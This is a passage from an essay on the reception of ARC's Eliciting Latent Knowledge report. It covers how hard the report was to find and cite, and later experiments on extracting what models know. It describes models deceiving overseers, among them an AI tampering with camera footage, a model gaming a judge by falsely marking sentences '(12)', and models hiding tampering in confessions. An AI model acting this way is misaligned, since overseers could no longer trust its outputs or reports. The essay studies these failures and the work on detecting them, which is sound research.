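Alexander's simpler story leaves out part of the original argument. His AI learns from rewards and punishments in simulated robberies and has no predictor that forecasts the footage. That forecast was ARC's reason for thinking that the AI knows about the tampering. Alexander assumed that a superintelligent AI would know. His readers could understand the two reporters well but be less clear about why there is any hidden knowledge to report.

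In return, they got some of the context that Orpheus16 had missed. Alexander quoted an objection from Nate Soares of MIRI, who thought an AI's abilities might suddenly generalise far beyond its training. Its concepts could then become unreadable to a reporter trained on the earlier system. If the reporter improved just as suddenly, people would need some other way to make sure it was still honest.

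## How visible the report was to academic machine learning

Most of the report's early readers found it through LessWrong, the EA Forum or people they knew in Berkeley. Academic machine-learning researchers are more likely to find new work through Google Scholar, conferences or arXiv, the free online archive where most of the field posts its papers, often before peer review. ARC announced its Google Doc on the forums and did not turn it into a paper.

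### Finding it, citing it, judging it

The report was free to read, but someone searching a paper archive for work on untruthful models would not find it. A former research consultant who summarised evidence for governments and companies recalled almost always leaving out anything that Google Scholar and the publication archives didn't index.

The report is also hard to cite precisely, because ARC could change the Google Doc at any time without changing its link. ARC did so to correct the mistake on page 42, so earlier citations now lead to a slightly different text. arXiv, by contrast, keeps each version of a paper, so readers can check which text an author meant.

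Researchers still cited the report. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, listed it as a 2022 ARC technical report. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) gives the full title and the month, December, while *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* dates it to 2021. Software that counts citations might treat these entries as different works because the years differ, though this won't confuse a human reader. Academics could evidently cite a Google Doc once they knew about it, so finding it was probably a bigger obstacle than citing it.

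Outsiders examined the problem closely during the contest, but ARC set the rules and judged the entries. No independent referee had to decide whether the counterexamples were plausible or whether the authors had overlooked related work.

The report also gave experimental researchers little to work with, since it had no dataset, trained model or score to beat. Christiano and colleagues knew this could be a problem, because many of the machine-learning researchers they had spoken to doubted the value of theoretical alignment work. One forum commenter found the report unusually well motivated from a mainstream machine-learning viewpoint, compared with other alignment research. But the commenter was imagining how the mainstream would see it, which is weaker evidence than what Christiano and colleagues had heard from researchers directly.

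### Should it have been a paper?

In 2022, an alignment researcher urged others to put their best forum posts on arXiv, arguing that more people would find the work, academics would be more comfortable citing it, and the visible citations would attract further readers. The researcher suggested ARC's report as a candidate, based only on its title. A commenter pointed to a preprint that grew out of a forum post on Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop working once people aim at it. Other papers cited the preprint 7 times in its first year and 50 more times after that.

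In 2023, an academic complained that people outside academia were writing for colleagues they already knew, and so missed strangers with useful expertise. The academic added, admitting that this was cynical, that not publishing protects researchers from competition, because anyone who wants to work on their topic has to talk to them. Another supporter of papers argued that reviewers catch work that duplicates earlier results, and that writing for them takes clearer thinking.

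A full-time alignment researcher replied that, for some projects, getting the results into a machine-learning conference would at least halve the amount of actual research done. The researcher had published no peer-reviewed papers on alignment, but claimed to have reached far more neuroscientists in other ways than the same effort spent on papers would have. The answer was that few people are that good at making themselves known. Publication is also a public good, so authors who consider only what they themselves gain or lose will publish too little.

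At least one pair of researchers has recorded how long it takes to turn a blog post into an arXiv paper. One logged 89 hours on the conversion, after spending perhaps 20 writing the original. The other estimated adding 20 to 60 hours and put the total at about 150. They spent much of this time on new text, figures and references that they thought improved the work, and some on typesetting problems.

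arXiv's moderators may then reject the result. They turned down one researcher's analysis of a small neural network as a printed web page, and again after the researcher had paid for proper typesetting, at a price of about $200. They also rejected a series of posts on brain-like AI. Its author suspected the single-column layout, the casual tone with its funny pictures, or the unusual mix of subjects. ARC's report has the layout, the tone and the pictures. On the other hand, a long conceptual report on power-seeking AI did get onto arXiv, more than a year after it first came out.

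Of these arguments, the points about search and stable citations apply fully to ARC's report. The suspicion about avoiding competition doesn't apply, because ARC paid strangers to work on its problem. The report also took more work than a quick blog post. One experienced researcher suggested 300 hours of work as a rough minimum for arXiv, and Cotra alone spent about a third of that on the report.

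The time required is a more serious objection, since 150 hours is almost four weeks of full-time work and ARC had two researchers. But a plain preprint, with the same content and no peer review, would probably have been worth attempting, especially if ARC had hired someone to do the formatting. A conference paper would have been a worse choice. To meet the usual page limit, the authors would have had to cut most of the proposals and counterexamples, the parts readers learned from, or move them to an appendix.

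### Turning the problem into experiments

Within a year, researchers began publishing experiments on related questions. Burns and colleagues shared ARC's worry that people rating answers will reward convincing falsehoods, and its hope that a model may still represent the truth internally. They worked without labels rather than looking for better human ones.

Their method takes a yes-or-no question and writes it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". A probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, gives the two versions probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ of being true. For each question, training minimises

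$$L=\left[p^+-(1-p^-)\right]^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2.$$

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1. The second is zero when at least one of them is 0, which stops the probe from answering 50% to everything.

Across ten datasets and five models, the probe averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for answers taken from the models' outputs. A similar probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions in the prompt to mislead the models. This strongly affected only one model, whose output accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy stayed above 82%. The method doesn't determine which of its two groups of answers means "Yes", so for these scores they used whichever labelling was more accurate.

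The breaker would still have an easy reply. Let $h$ be 1 if a person would answer "Yes" and 0 if they would answer "No". A probe with $p^+=h$ and $p^-=1-h$ has

$$L=[h-h]^2+\min(h,1-h)^2=0.$$

Human beliefs therefore satisfy the test as well as the truth does, so the test does not rule out the human simulator, and the method fails in the worst case. In practice, the probe can find human opinion only if the model represents it in a suitable form, and experiments are needed to determine whether it does.

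The quirky models came closer to ARC's problem, and the paper about them explicitly builds on the report. The 96 models answer correctly for "Alice" and make systematic mistakes only for "Bob". In the addition task, for example, Bob calls a sum true if its first digit is one too high. The main test trained a probe on Alice's easy questions and applied it to Bob's hard ones. The right answer and the model's answer are the same on Alice's questions, so the probe could learn to track either, an ambiguity much like the one in the SmartVault's training data.

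They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true example above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5. A probe trained to copy Bob scored 0.53 on his hard questions, and one trained and tested on Alice's correct answers scored 0.87. The best method trained only on Alice's easy questions closed 75% of the gap between these scores, reaching just under 0.8. On science questions it closed only 40%. The method from Burns and colleagues closed 15% when trained without labels on all the examples, as its inventors had intended.

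The researchers also tried mechanistic anomaly detection, using Alice's easy questions as the normal cases. Their detector distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95.

These numbers are encouraging, but the experiment leaves out the worst case and most of the difficulty of translating between human and machine concepts. Bob's mistakes in the examples above follow a rule that takes one line to write down. The researchers also could score the probes only on questions whose answers they already knew, while ARC was most worried about questions that people can't answer.

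*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) kept the report's premise that measurements, such as a camera feed, can be unreliable. It trained models on several measurements of an outcome, then tested whether probes or further training could recover the outcome itself. The methods could learn only from cases where the measurements were accurate. The paper on quirky models points out that nobody had trained these models on the true answers, so they are less like an AI that knows more than its overseers.

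"Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering" says that researchers could do much of the follow-up work with the AI systems of the time, and that improving the techniques should take less background knowledge than building new benchmarks. A researcher could therefore make progress without first reading the 41,000-word ELK report.

Later experiments moved further from the report. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it, as in the party game Taboo. The word was in neither the training data nor the prompt. They recovered it both with black-box methods and with methods that examine the model's internals. This shows that a model can hold a secret that researchers can extract, but the secret was a single word that anyone would understand.

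*MechELK* (2026) includes questions from the quirky-model work among its tests, so an experiment inspired by the report has become a benchmark for others. Its main score is the share of questions on which the extracted answer matches the known truth. The stress tests by Canavan and colleagues are more like the breaker's role.

A paper can cite the report without conveying its argument. ARC published the report before Burns and colleagues found that models represent truth internally, and it had found no method of eliciting knowledge that survived its own counterexamples. *Split Personality Training* (2026) presents Burns and colleagues' finding as a motivation for such methods and cites ARC's report for them.

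### The argument about confessions

A forum discussion in January 2026 tested how well people remembered the report. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, described training a model to follow its answer with a confession, which earns reward only for honesty. A model that cheats on a programming task can keep the reward for cheating and earn another for admitting it. The authors argued that honesty should usually be the easiest way to earn the second reward, since a judge can check a specific admission more easily than search the whole answer for faults.

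They tested this with a judge that was bad at counting words. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that were supposed to have 12 words but didn't, and the judge got worse at catching these failures. The same judge scored the confessions, yet their accuracy rose throughout training to almost 100%.

The authors posted a copy, *Why we are excited about confession!*, on the Alignment Forum two days later. One commenter said they had mostly rediscovered the point where the ELK contest had started four years earlier, and complained that they hadn't considered basic problems Christiano and colleagues had already described.

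A confession does resemble the reporter's answer, because it is a second output whose reward depends on what a judge can check. If a model tampers with something in a way that no judge would notice, it can get full reward for a confession that leaves out the tampering. Another commenter gave the example of a judge with a 0.1% chance of noticing the tampering, but a 5% chance of misunderstanding an honest explanation and marking it as wrong. The model then does better by keeping quiet.

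One reply was that confessing is still safer unless the model can predict perfectly what the judge will believe. The authors said they were testing judges with more computing time than the model, and a heavy penalty for leaving any tampering out of a confession. They do not seem to have answered the criticism that they overlooked earlier work.

The post by Barak and colleagues doesn't mention ELK, but this is weak evidence that they hadn't read the report. The post is an informal follow-up to a longer paper and doesn't claim a worst-case solution. They acknowledged that a model might confess honestly when people ask about something but not reveal things people didn't know to ask about.

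Someone else in the thread, who knew the report only from the retelling on Astral Codex Ten, doubted that its premises fit language models. In that version, the AI seems to learn its behaviour almost from scratch through rewards, so a few wrongly rewarded thefts can teach it to fool people. A language model first learns a great deal from text, and later training mostly strengthens or weakens tendencies it already has, so an honest tendency might survive some mistaken ratings.

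This is a fair objection to Alexander's story, but it applies less directly to ARC's, where only the reporter learns from people's answers. A former contest entrant replied that the problem was bias rather than random noise in the ratings. Labels from people who have been fooled all favour the human simulator, so adding more of them doesn't cancel the error.

The LessWrong moderator who picked the post for wider attention had not seen anyone else discuss the idea of confessions, though they appreciated the comparisons with ELK. So even people on the site where ARC had announced its report didn't necessarily connect new work with it. Putting the report on arXiv would have made it easier to find, but only for people who thought to look for it.

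### Where such work can go now

ARC later used both formats. In November 2022 it posted on arXiv *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, a paper about reasoning that falls short of proof. Christiano's informal post on mechanistic anomaly detection came out the same month.

There is now also a journal, the Alignment Journal, for research that deserves closer checking than a blog post gets but doesn't suit a machine-learning conference. In early September 2026, it was inviting selected authors to submit papers and planned to open submissions to everyone in October. Christiano is on its advisory board.

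The journal's founders wanted to pay reviewers, and the reviewers write an abstract to accompany each accepted paper. According to *An alignment journal features and policies*, reviewers stay anonymous until the journal accepts a paper, when it publishes their names by default. Each article has a permanent, citable version.

The Alignment Journal asks for claims that would still matter without any particular model, dataset or benchmark. It accepts conceptual arguments "precise enough to be wrong", and would like more negative results, including counterexamples to claimed guarantees. Much of ARC's report seems to qualify, though reviewers might well ask what it means for a model to "know" something. The editors commonly decline benchmark and dataset papers without review, so the experiments that made ELK familiar to machine-learning researchers might be harder to publish there than the report.

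Even this journal normally requires authors to put their paper in a standard archive such as arXiv first. It makes exceptions for types of paper that the appropriate archive doesn't allow, but a Google Doc alone would not ordinarily be enough.
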